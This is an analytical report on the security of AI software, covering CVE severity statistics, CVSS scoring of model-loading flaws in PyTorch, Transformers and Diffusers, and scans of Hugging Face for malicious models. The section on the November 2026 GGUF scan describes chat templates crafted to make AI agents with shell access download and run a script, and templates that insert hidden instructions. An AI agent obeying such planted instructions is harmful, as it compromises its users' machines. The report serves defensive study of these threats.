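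The supply chain category had 114 CVEs, with 52 in 2025, 26 in 2024 and 36 in earlier years. If they were severe as often as CVEs in general, about 49 of them (43%) would be severe, using the general share for 2025 and 2024 and the 2023 share for all earlier years. The actual number is 53. Chance variation in a count of this size is about five either way, so the category would be unremarkable if all 114 CVEs had scores. The more of them were unscored, the worse the category would look, because the 53 severe ones would make up a larger share of those with scores.

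On this evidence, AI supply chain vulnerabilities are about as severe as vulnerabilities in general, and possibly more so. The category stands out in the Trend Micro table largely because several other categories have such low shares of high and critical vulnerabilities, and missing scores may have lowered those shares the most. A share of around half is still serious for anyone who has to fix the flaws, but it is common across software.

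### A hand-labelled count of 529 vulnerabilities

Severity shares don't show where in AI software the flaws occur or what causes them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) answered these questions for software built around large language models in an earlier paper also titled *SoK*. They use "supply chain" to mean all the tools people use to build, run and connect these models. Their count is therefore much larger than the one in Trend Micro's supply chain category, even though it covers only January 2023 to October 2024.

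The researchers gathered more than 4,000 reports from the CVE list, GitHub's database, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people who report flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates and unrelated projects, they read the remaining 597 reports and kept 529, from 75 projects. Two researchers independently labelled a trial batch, and their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the definitions, tried again and reached 0.91. A third researcher settled the remaining disagreements. The resulting categories are therefore more trustworthy than labels from a language model with no published error rate.

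Half of the flaws (266) were in applications and the tools that connect them to models, including 210 in the applications themselves or their user interfaces. Another 226 were in software for training, running and managing models. Tools for logging and day-to-day operations were the largest group there, with 124 flaws, and training frameworks had 67. Software that mainly runs models to get answers had only seven flaws, as did tools that compress models.

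Most of the causes were familiar from ordinary software. The most common single cause was path traversal, with 130 cases, in which a program accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it is supposed to use. Injection flaws of several types accounted for 133 cases, including 28 in which a program used a model's output without checking it. Deserialization accounted for 27 cases, or 5.1%. This is close to the 5.7% that Girnus and colleagues found, although the two datasets cover some of the same software and probably share some CVEs.

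Model files can do harm in ways other than deserialization, so the 5% figure understates their role. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which TorchServe, a tool for running models on a server, accepted model archives containing crafted file paths, which let an attacker write files elsewhere on the machine. They counted this as path traversal. Still, most of the 529 flaws lie in web pages, permissions and the handling of requests, so they would exist even in a system that never loaded a model from an untrusted source.

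The distribution partly reflects where people looked for vulnerabilities. Two-thirds of the 597 reports appeared on huntr, so projects in its reward programme are likely to be over-represented. AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and Paddle together account for a third of the final 529. Similarly, in the Trend Micro data, AI CVEs jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's systematic security checks of its own TensorFlow library.

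Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities. They judged 24 of the fixes ineffective, and these led to 34 further vulnerabilities. For example, MLflow's developers tried to stop attackers from deleting files outside the permitted folder, but their revised check still mishandled some encoded paths, which led to a second CVE. One mistake can therefore appear in a count several times, and a project that discloses each failed fix will look worse than one that doesn't.

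How researchers look for flaws can affect the severity of what they find, as well as its location. Of the 35 AI-related cases in the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's bug bounty programme, eight (23%) were critical, compared with 11.1% of all scored AI CVEs. Girnus and colleagues take this as a sign of where attackers' interests are heading. A simpler explanation is that people who submit flaws for a reward look for serious ones. The difference may also be much smaller than it appears, because with only 35 cases the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 39%.

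### Kaspersky's figures for 2026

*The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), from the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 119 were critical, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025. Like Trend Micro, Kaspersky sells products it recommends as part of the remedy.

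The number of critical vulnerabilities grew more slowly than the total, so their share must have fallen. The growth rates imply about 94 vulnerabilities in the last quarter of 2025, of which about 24 or 25 were critical. That is roughly a quarter, compared with 13% in the second quarter of 2026. Kaspersky doesn't give the number of high-severity flaws, so its severe share can't be compared with Trend Micro's.

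The two companies also count different things. Girnus and colleagues at Trend Micro found 2,130 AI CVEs in 2025, an average of more than 500 per quarter, while Kaspersky's figures imply fewer than 100 for the last quarter of that year. Trend Micro's inclusion of GPU drivers explains only part of the gap, because its LLM category alone had 756 CVEs in 2025, an average of 189 per quarter. Joining the two series would produce a trend that neither company observed.

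Kaspersky's full report, *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026), draws on the CVE list, the Russian state database BDU and GitHub's advisories. It counts a flaw as critical only if it scores above 9.0, which excludes flaws scoring exactly 9.0 that CVSS rates as critical. The report also mentions more than 200 CVEs in the quarter for one AI agent project, OpenClaw. If Kaspersky included these among the 935, they make up over a fifth of the total.

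Segal and colleagues found that the same project, OpenClaw, had more advisories than any other in GitHub's database, with 629 of the 10,492 that GitHub published and reviewed in 2026 up to late September. Even without OpenClaw, the 2026 total would be well over twice that of any of the previous three years. AI flaws have increased along with other vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records of all kinds from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

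Kaspersky does not publish a separate total for supply chain vulnerabilities. The most common weaknesses it identifies in AI software are poor access control, faulty authentication and injection, but vulnerabilities of undetermined type have been the largest group in every quarter since the start of 2025. The figures therefore neither support nor contradict Girnus and colleagues' ranking. Wang and colleagues also recorded injection and poor access control among the main causes for the earlier period.

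### What the NVD change does to later counts

NIST cut back its vulnerability scoring on 15 April 2026, two weeks into Kaspersky's second quarter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CVE submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) notes that records outside NIST's priority groups now rely mainly on what the issuer supplied.

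Many vulnerability records used to have two severity scores, one from the issuer and one from NIST. When NIST announced that it would provide separate scores only on request, it described them as duplicated effort. That may have been true for well-run issuers, but the second score also gave readers an independent opinion when the issuer was the vendor of the flawed product. The separate scores NIST still provides will mostly be for flaws that somebody already considers important, so they will not be a representative sample.

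Older records are affected too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST moved its backlog of CVEs to "Not Scheduled", except for those in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Backlogged CVEs with known attacks are therefore more likely than the rest to get an NVD score. Counting only records with NVD scores may overstate the share that are severe, while treating unscored records as not severe will understate it.

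This is unlikely to affect all AI categories equally. CVEs in a driver that federal agencies use may stay in the queue for scoring, while those in a small open-source tool for downloading models depend on their issuer for a score. If the issuer gives none, the tool's CVEs will lower the severe share of the supply chain category in any count that works as Trend Micro's appears to. The category could then fall in the ranking even if the software hasn't changed. The problem affects Lbath and colleagues' count less because they leave out unscored records and look for the issuer's score first, though they have to rely on the issuer's judgement.

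The move to CVSS version 4 adds a similar difficulty. Trend Micro used version 3 scores for its count, but 26.5% of the advisories in the reference set of Segal and colleagues had only a version 4 score. If these were as severe as the rest but counted as not severe, the set's severe share would drop from 50% to about 36%. Comparing that 36% with an older figure would wrongly suggest an improvement.

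## Analyses of individual flaws: why model loading scores high

When a flaw lets a model run code on the machine that loads it, almost any analyst will rate it severe. Analysts may disagree about whether the attack comes over the network, or whether loading a model counts as an action by the victim, but the CVSS version 3.1 formula produces a score of at least 7.0 either way.

### The formula, worked for a model that runs code

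The base score adds a number for the damage an attack does to a number for how easy the attack is to carry out. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives a weight to every value an analyst can choose, and the equations, which also appear in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, combine the weights. If the harm stays under one security authority (scope unchanged), there are four steps:

1. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
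2. Impact = 6.42 × combined impact
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
4. Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Code that runs during loading can usually read, change and delete the user's files, so the analyst rates all three impacts as high. Each high rating has a weight of 0.56, so the combined impact is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.9148, which gives an impact score of 5.873. The flaw then needs only a little more than one of the 3.887 possible exploitability points to count as severe.

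Someone who uploads a model to a public hub needs no account on the victim's machine, so the analyst will choose "none" for privileges required (0.85). The analyst must still decide whether the attack vector is network (0.85) or local (0.55), whether the complexity is low (0.77) or high (0.44), and whether user interaction is none (0.85) or required (0.62).

| How the analyst reads the attack | Exploitability | Sum with impact of 5.873 | Base score |
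|---|---|---|---|
| Over the network, with no action by the victim | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 (critical) |
| Over the network, and the victim must load the model | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 (high) |
| Through a local file that the victim must load | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 (high) |
| Over the network, the victim must load the model, and the attack is hard to time | 1.620 | 7.493 | 7.5 (high) |
| Through a local file that the victim must load, and the attack is hard to time | 1.048 | 6.921 | 7.0 (high) |

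The formula always rounds up, so 8.708 becomes 8.8 and the last row just reaches the high band. A flaw with full impact scores at least 7.0, whatever the other metrics are, as long as the attacker needs neither prior privileges nor physical access to the machine. If the analyst decides that the code also escapes from a sandbox, a slightly different equation applies and the 8.8 becomes 9.6.

Most of the score comes from the attacker's ability to run code, and loading itself adds little. If a crafted model could only crash the program that opened it, availability would be the only high impact, and a network attack that requires the user to load the model would score 6.5 (medium).

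### Six flaws in three libraries

The oldest of six recent flaws, CVE-2025-32434, was in the PyTorch setting that restricts loading to weights. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the advisory in *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*. According to the advisory, PyTorch's documentation treated this setting as safe, and people turned it on because they knew that loading without it was dangerous. The person who reported the flaw found that a model could run code even with the setting on. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as vulnerable. The developers fixed the flaw in 2.6.0, which also made the restriction the default.

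The other five concern consent, which users of Hugging Face's libraries give by setting `trust_remote_code`, the option to trust a publisher's Python code. CVE-2026-4372 let a model bypass this option in Transformers. According to the full record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), another public database, a crafted configuration file could name a second repository in a setting meant for the library's internal use. The loader then fetched and ran code from that repository with all the victim's privileges and no visible sign. The option did not cover this way of supplying code, though it covered others.

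Sources differ on who was exposed. The CVE record lists all versions before 5.3.0, which contains the fix, as affected. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the kernels package. It estimates 232 million downloads over the six months the flaw was active, though a single automated system can download the library many times. The base score doesn't reflect the package requirement, which matters to anyone deciding how soon to upgrade.

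Three more flaws were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The security company Zafran published an analysis of them in July 2026. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zafran had told Hugging Face about two of them on 19 March, and that the corrected version, 0.38.0, came out on 1 May. In all three, Diffusers ran the consent check while downloading the model, and a different part of the library loaded the code afterwards.

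CVE-2026-44827 came from a small error in handling a missing value. If the user had not requested custom code, the check passed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, a later step then turned the missing request into a file name and ran the file of that name if the repository contained one. The victim only had to load the model normally. The description lists version 0.37.0 as vulnerable.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three situations, and OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) lists every release before 0.38.0 as vulnerable to them. In the first, a user loaded a model from one repository and custom code from another, and the library checked the first repository's files but ran code from the second. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, with custom code from either the hub or the folder itself. Because the model didn't need to be downloaded, the library never called the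 function that contained the check, and it ran the custom code unchecked.

The difficulty in exploiting CVE-2026-45804 was timing. The library fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, so an attacker who changed the configuration between the two could add code after the check had passed. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, according to Mascellino, and the attack worked only on a first download, before the machine had its own copy. The researchers pointed out that a popular repository is downloaded so often that an attacker could still catch some users by chance.

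The Hacker News reports that each of the Diffusers flaws stems from a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks something and acts on it later, when it may have changed. This describes CVE-2026-45804 exactly but fits the other two more loosely. In those, nothing has to change between the check and the use, because the program either checks the wrong thing or skips the check.

The Diffusers developers responded by moving the check into the function that fetches and caches Python code, which every such load must call. A function with the same name in Transformers is part of the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-80047. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from the disclosure centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that one loading route in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 calls this function before asking for consent. If the user says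 no, the publisher's code does not run, but a copy stays on the disk. On a system that reuses its cache, a later load of a model the user does trust might pick up the planted file.

CERT/CC told Hugging Face about this on 4 August 2026. When it published the note on 1 September, it had no statement from the company and knew of no fix. It advises users not to use that route with untrusted repositories and to check the cache for unexpected files. The library's usual routes for configurations, models, tokenizers and image processors all check for permission before fetching anything, so the developers evidently chose the right order but missed a case. Putting the check inside the fetching function, as Diffusers now does, would mean programmers don't have to remember to add it each time.

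The PyTorch flaw is a different kind of failure because the safeguard was a filter on what a file may do, not a request for permission. The result for users was much the same, since a model could run code even with the recommended protection on.

| Flaw | Vulnerable versions | Fixed in | Scorer | First half of the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 | Probably the NVD | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 9.8 |
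| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers 0.37.0 | 0.38.0 | GitHub | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | GitHub | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 | huntr | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Score from press reports | Probably AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | No fix by 1 September 2026 | None in the CERT/CC note | – | – |

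In the vectors, AV is the attack vector (N for network, L for local), AC the attack complexity, PR the privileges required and UI the user interaction (N for none, R for required). The four published vectors all end with unchanged scope and high impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The vector for CVE-2026-45804 is inferred from its score and the timing problem. GitHub's vector for CVE-2026-44827 appears in AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-44827 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026).

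### Where the scorers disagree

The five scored flaws score between 7.5 and 9.8, as expected from the formula. The victims all do roughly the same thing, running a program that loads somebody else's model, but the scorers describe it differently. GitHub treated the Diffusers attacks as coming over the network. For the Transformers flaw, the bounty platform huntr chose a local attack vector, which accounts for the whole difference between 8.8 and 7.8. The PyTorch scorer decided that the victim does not have to do anything. With GitHub's choices for Diffusers, the PyTorch flaw would have scored 8.8 and been rated high instead of critical.

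CISA's assessments show a similar split. The agency adds a few judgements to many CVEs, including whether an attacker could automate the attack. It judged that an attacker could do this with the PyTorch flaw but not with the Transformers flaw, though it rated the technical impact of both as total.

These differences are between similar flaws, so they could reflect something particular to each. Two scores for the same flaw would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. The PyTorch flaw has a 9.3 from GitHub and a later 9.8, but GitHub used CVSS version 4.0 and the 9.8 uses a different version. The two scores are based on the same choices for every metric the versions share. The 9.8 probably came from the NVD, because it was added on 28 May 2025 together with a machine-readable product list of the kind NVD staff compile.

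NVD staff analysed the record for the Transformers flaw and left huntr's score as the only one, but they disagreed with huntr about the type of weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists both huntr's label, a missing control on serialization, and NIST's label, deserialization of untrusted data. GitHub labelled two of the Diffusers flaws as code injection. A count of deserialization flaws would include the PyTorch flaw, leave out those in Diffusers, and include the Transformers flaw only if it used NIST's label. The deserialization figures of 5 to 6% in the counts of AI flaws therefore probably miss some flaws that endanger people in the same way.

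Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch*, a security vendor's page, gives the PyTorch flaw the oddest score of any in this group. Its version 3.1 vector combines high complexity with a low impact on integrity and no other impact, for a score of 3.7. The same page labels the flaw critical and repeats GitHub's version 4.0 vector, which has three high impacts. The low score looks more like a data error than a deliberate disagreement, but software that reads only the version 3.1 vector would rank the flaw near the bottom of the list.

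The disagreement comes from choosing the eight values, not from calculating the score. Dixit and colleagues wrote their own CVSS 3.1 calculator, and it matched the published scores for all 86,870 CVEs in their dataset. They also trained a small language model to choose the values from a CVE's written description alone. It reproduced the official vector exactly for 48.8% of the 2024 CVEs and got one value wrong for another 25.5%. These figures measure how well the model imitates the NVD, and two human analysts might agree more or less often.

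The model was right more than 90% of the time about attack vector, complexity, user interaction and scope. Dixit and colleagues say this is because descriptions nearly always state them. It was least accurate on privileges required, at about 79%. For loader flaws, though, privileges required is the easy metric, since nobody doubts that an uploader needs no privileges on the victim's machine. People disagree instead about attack vector and user interaction, which are usually plain from the description.

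The trained model also tended to give high scores. It predicted 9.8 for 20% of the CVEs, nearly twice the NVD's share, and the researchers noticed that it relied on the usual scores for similar weaknesses when a description was terse. If automated scoring fills the gap left by NIST's cutback, it could well rate terse reports of code execution as critical more often than a careful analyst would.

### JFrog's lower ratings

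JFrog, which sells software for managing and scanning packages, thinks most critical scores are too high. For its *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025), JFrog re-rated about 140 high-profile CVEs from 2024 and lowered 88% of the critical ratings and 57% of the high ones. In its press release, the company restated the 88% figure as the better-known claim that only 12% of the critical CVEs deserved their rating.

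That 12% is probably two CVEs. The labels on JFrog's chart suggest that the sample had 17 critical and 37 high CVEs, and the percentages fit, since 15 of 17 is 88% and 21 of 37 is 57%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of critical CVEs that deserved the rating runs from about 3% to 34%. JFrog got a similar result the year before, when it lowered 85% of critical ratings in a set of 212 CVEs, so the finding that most critical ratings were too high is more certain than the exact percentage.

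Some of the lowering also occurs because critical is the top band, so a second analyst who disagrees with a critical rating can only lower it. The high CVEs are a fairer test because their ratings could move either way. JFrog raised one of the 37 and lowered 21, which suggests that its researchers consider something that the public scores omit.

JFrog looks at how often a flaw is usable in practice. Its rating takes account of the configuration an attack needs, and the company also built scanners to check whether those conditions held in its customers' software. Of 183 CVEs from 2024, 117 (64%) were usable in no more than a fifth of the software containing the vulnerable component, and 27 (15%) in more than four-fifths. The scanners found no usable case for 63 of the CVEs. Whether a flaw was usable depended on the configuration for 74% of the CVEs, on whether the program ever reached the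 faulty code for 21%, and on the operating environment for the rest. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) has similar results, with 66% of CVEs rarely usable and 12% highly exploitable. Unlike the 12% from 2025, this figure is a share of all the CVEs the company analysed and does not concern critical ratings.

JFrog sells the scanning that this argument recommends. The argument is reasonable, but FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* puts such local conditions in the optional environmental metrics, not in the base score. Suppose a team loads outside models only in an isolated container that holds no passwords and nothing else of value. For that team, the three impacts of a Diffusers flaw are low, and recalculating with them lowers the score from 8.8 to 6.3. A company whose server fetches whatever model a customer names cannot justify that reduction, and an average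 over other people's software does not make its own server safer.

JFrog's samples cover software in general, but two of its examples suggest how its discount would apply to model loaders. A flaw in the Go language's TIFF image reader was usable in 99.6% of cases, because the reader is meant to open images from strangers. A flaw in an XML library was usable in fewer than 10%, because the attacker needed control over a value that programmers normally set themselves. CVE-2026-44827 resembles the image flaw, since the ordinary loading call with no extra options was enough. CVE-2026-4372 needed an additional package, CVE-2026-44513 needed custom code or a local copy of the model, and CVE-2026-45804 needed luck. An analyst using JFrog's method would probably keep the score for CVE-2026-44827 and lower the other three.

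### Other explanations for the high scores

The formula explains why a given loader flaw scores high. It can explain the severe share of a whole category only to the extent that the category consists of flaws that let an attacker run code. AI software has too few loader flaws for them alone to account for its severe share. But any flaw that gives an attacker full control, including command injection in a web interface, gets the same 5.873 points, so the formula applies to much more than model files. Other fields also have many such flaws. JFrog's 2025 figures include 615 scored CVEs for 2024 in Python packages of every kind, of which 94 were critical and 244 high. That is 55% severe, or slightly less if the seven unscored CVEs are included.

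Another explanation is that the flaws are severe, which seems right about the impact of the ones described here. SC Media lists cloud credentials, access keys and private datasets among the things an attacker could have taken through the Transformers flaw. This explanation is consistent with the scoring arithmetic, because the three high impact ratings reflect the same severity. It differs from the view that analysts assume the worst only for users who load models in an isolated environment.

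Bug bounties probably raise the share of severe flaws, though nobody has measured by how much. If a programme pays most for code execution, researchers will look for that and leave smaller flaws in the same library unreported, so the severe share rises even though the software is no worse. The record of CVE-2026-4372 links to a bounty report on huntr, where most of the reports that Wang and colleagues collected had also appeared. A security company, which has its own reasons to publicise serious findings, reported the Diffusers flaws. A good test would be to compare the severity of flaws that maintainers find in their own libraries with the severity of those that paid outsiders find in the same code.

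The newness of the code is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Some of these flaws arrived with new features. The Transformers configuration flaw lasted about six months if SC Media's version range is right, and the file-writing flaw dates only from version 4.49.0. But the advisory for CVE-2026-44513 lists affected versions back to the first release of Diffusers, and PyTorch is not a new project. Hurried development should also produce flaws of every severity, so it would raise the number of CVEs, but it would raise the severe share only if new features were unusually likely to involve running other people's code. That may be true of model libraries, because they constantly add support for new network designs, often by letting publishers supply the code.

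The last possible explanation is that issuers score generously. JFrog says its early analysis of CISA's scores found them even higher than the NVD's. In the one case here that could show whether running a bounty programme encourages generous scoring, huntr scored strictly. Its description calls the Transformers flaw critical, but the vector it chose gives 7.8, a full point below GitHub's scores for very similar flaws. An issuer's habits matter less for flaws that run code than for those that don't, since generous scoring can move a code-execution flaw from high to critical but even the strictest reading is severe. For CVE-2026-80047, which doesn't itself run code, an analyst who counts only the unwanted file could rate it as a network attack with a low impact on integrity, for a score of 4.3. Another might assume that the planted file eventually runs, call the attack complex, and arrive at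 7.5.

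## Scans of public model hubs

CVE records leave out most harmful uploads. The best evidence of how common these uploads are comes from automated scans of a hub's public files for signs of danger. Published counts for Hugging Face range from five malicious repositories to 51,700 flagged models, mostly because the scans counted different things.

### What a scanner reads

A scanner has to examine a dangerous file without running the code in it. For a pickle file, it lists the stored instructions in readable form without executing them. It then checks the Python functions the file would import against a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run operating system commands. Keras, a machine learning framework, lets a model's author include Python code in a "Lambda layer", so scanners also look for these layers. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, stores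 the chat template in the model file. A GGUF scanner can read the template and check for stray data after the last tensor.

Hugging Face runs a pickle scanner and an antivirus program on uploads, and displays results from JFrog and another security company, Protect AI. A file that fails gets a label such as "unsafe" or "suspicious" on the model's page, but people can still download it. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, which predates the company's work with the hub, noted that developers who downloaded a flagged model through code got no warning. In May 2026, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* described a model that ran commands and read sensitive files when he loaded it in a controlled setting. The hub had already flagged the model as unsafe, but it was still public.

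These scanners never prompt the model, so they cannot test how it responds or detect a backdoor in its weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, an investigation of GGUF templates, explicitly excludes weights and training data.

Even code is hard to judge from a list of imports. Python's `getattr` function fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but legitimate libraries also use it routinely. JFrog (2025) describes a harmless test file whose name indicated that any detection would be a false positive. The hub's scanners marked it unsafe because it used `getattr`.

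### Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models

Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face's public files in October 2024. Its paper *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company's scanner, Guardian, had covered 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model. The formats included pickle and its relative Joblib, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and llamafile.

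Guardian flags models that can run arbitrary code "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This rule is sensible for a company deciding what to allow on its machines, but it means that the 51,700 flagged models include some made without malicious intent. Protect AI does not say how many its analysts confirmed as malicious.

The Next Web (2026) nevertheless cited both totals in May 2026 when arguing that the problem of malicious models "has scaled". The totals were 13 months old by then, and totals from a single date cannot show growth. Comparing them with Protect AI's earlier scan does not reliably show growth either. The earlier scan covered more than 400,000 models and found 3,354 (about 0.8%) that could run code on loading or in use, whereas the 51,700 are 3.7% of the repositories in the later scan. But the company had added formats and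 four new detection modules in between, and the later scan covered about three versions of each repository on average, any of which could produce a flag.

The earlier scan shows how much a count depends on the scanner. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 models as unsafe, mainly because its scanner was less capable and checked only pickle files at the time.

The total later fell, for reasons that are unclear. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) samples Protect AI's public database, which contained 16,977 flagged models in January 2026, a third of the earlier number. The hub may have deleted some of the models, or Protect AI, which had said it was working to reduce false alarms, may have tightened its criteria. The paper calls these models vulnerable rather than malicious and focuses mainly on the software that uses them.

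In early 2025, JFrog examined every model on the hub that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. More than 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and JFrog argues that people learn to ignore a label they see so often. The company was launching a rival scanner on the hub, so it had an interest in reporting a high false positive rate. It also counts a flag on a benign model as a mistake, while under Protect AI's rule the flag is correct if the model can run arbitrary code.

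### The MalHug study

Academic evidence supports JFrog's view of pickle flags. For *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They analysed 176,386 datasets and 705,991 model repositories, 133,058 of which were empty.

Like other scanners, MalHug starts by listing dangerous functions. It then extracts the suspicious code and traces how data moves through it. Reading the user's name is unremarkable, for example, but passing it to a function that contacts an outside server looks like theft. MalHug also searches for text patterns typical of malware. Experienced researchers manually reviewed what was left.

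The first stage produced 3,853 hits in pickle files, of which 3,775 (98%) were uses of `getattr`. The researchers inspected those and found none that were malicious. This scan counted function calls, whereas JFrog counted models, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but both suggest that nearly all such hits are harmless.

The full process left 91 malicious models (76 in pickle formats and 15 in Keras) and nine malicious dataset scripts. One of the scripts stole passwords saved in Chrome. Only 6,578 of the datasets had a loading script, so about one script in 730 was malicious.

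Zhao and colleagues list proofs of concept among the behaviours they found, so the 91 models probably include some harmless demonstrations. Ten came from one account, star23. Its owner had labelled them "for research use", but they opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine.

More of the malicious files dated from the first half of 2024 than from any earlier period, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that attacks were escalating. This is weak evidence, because they could only find files still on the hub in 2024, and people had had more time to notice and delete older malicious files.

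Nguyen and colleagues briefly describe two other academic studies. Casey and colleagues examined whether malicious code in model files runs during loading, which a list of imports cannot show. Siddiq and colleagues found that unsafe formats remain common although safer ones are available.

### The Malspark scan of November 2026

MalHug did not search GGUF files, because Zhao and colleagues knew of no way to inject code through them and classed the format as secure. Two years later, Malspark, a security researcher's project, found malicious models in that format. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan on 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, and five were malicious.

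Two accounts had uploaded the five. One, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" language models with a trojan attached to the end of each file. The trojan gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. Software that runs GGUF models ignores that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the trojan could not start by itself. The account then changed the chat templates so that every reply began with a command that would start the trojan, but only if the user ran it.

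The other account, timdedid, posted three copies of a single model. Its template was designed to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Mir2k changed the templates on the day of the scan, so a scanner that read only templates would have passed both models a day earlier, though one that checked for data after the last tensor could already have caught them. Faisal dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November, while a Japanese account, HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, gives 14 and 16 November. By the day of the scan, the trojan had been on the hub for between two and twelve days.

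The scanner that Malspark released checks only GGUF files. If the scan worked the same way, it counted the other three million repositories without searching them and would have missed any malicious pickle files they contained. The count of five is best read as applying only to GGUF files.

Other definitions give higher numbers even for GGUF. The project page *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates in an audit of 185,000 models, about six times Malspark's rate. *Canary* counts templates that change a model's output, for instance by inserting hidden instructions or suppressing content, whether or not they involve malware. Uploads and deletions between the scans may also explain part of the difference.

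### Why the counts differ so much

The broadest count includes every model in a format that can carry code. Zhao and colleagues found 335,893 models in PyTorch's pickle-based formats, nearly half of the repositories they examined. Almost all of those are presumably ordinary models that their publishers saved in PyTorch's usual way.

A count of suspicious functions is smaller but still consists mostly of benign models. It also includes files made to test scanners. For example, the hub marks six files as unsafe in nono31's *malicious-models-repo*, whose name suggests that it was not meant to deceive anyone. Hugging Face's documentation also links to a repository with a flagged file to show readers what a report looks like.

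Proofs of concept are harder to classify. JFrog complains that the hub's scanners gave only the "suspicious" label to a model whose hidden code opens the Windows calculator. JFrog considers the model malicious because the same method could run harmful code, but opening a calculator does no damage. People misjudge proofs of concept too. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte file as suspicious, and the uploader replied that the file demonstrated a missing check in a GGUF reader and came with a full explanation.

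A count of suspect models can shrink considerably on inspection. JFrog disclosed about a hundred models in February 2024, but Ars Technica (2024) reports that most seemed to be harmless proofs of concept and that JFrog considered ten "truly malicious". The intent behind even the dangerous ones is sometimes unclear. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that one of them, goober2, apparently came from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made it.

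The account behind goober2 was called baller423. MalHug later found similar code in a model called baller10, and Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two more malicious models, one named ballr7. The three investigations may therefore have counted the work of the same few people, so their totals should not be added together. These models gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded them, whether or not a researcher had built them.

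| Scan | Date | Examined | What counted as a hit | Hits | Hits per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, formats only | July 2024 | 705,991 model repositories | PyTorch's pickle-based formats | 335,893 | 476,000 |
| Protect AI, Guardian | To April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 36,700 |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Before October 2024 | Over 400,000 models | Functions that can run code | 3,354 | At most 8,400 |
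| *Canary* | – | 185,000 GGUF models | Templates that secretly alter behaviour | 24 | 130 |
| Zhao and colleagues, MalHug | July 2024 | 705,991 model repositories | Malicious code, after review by hand | 91 | 129 |
| Malspark | November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | Trojans, or templates that lead to malware | 5 | 22 |

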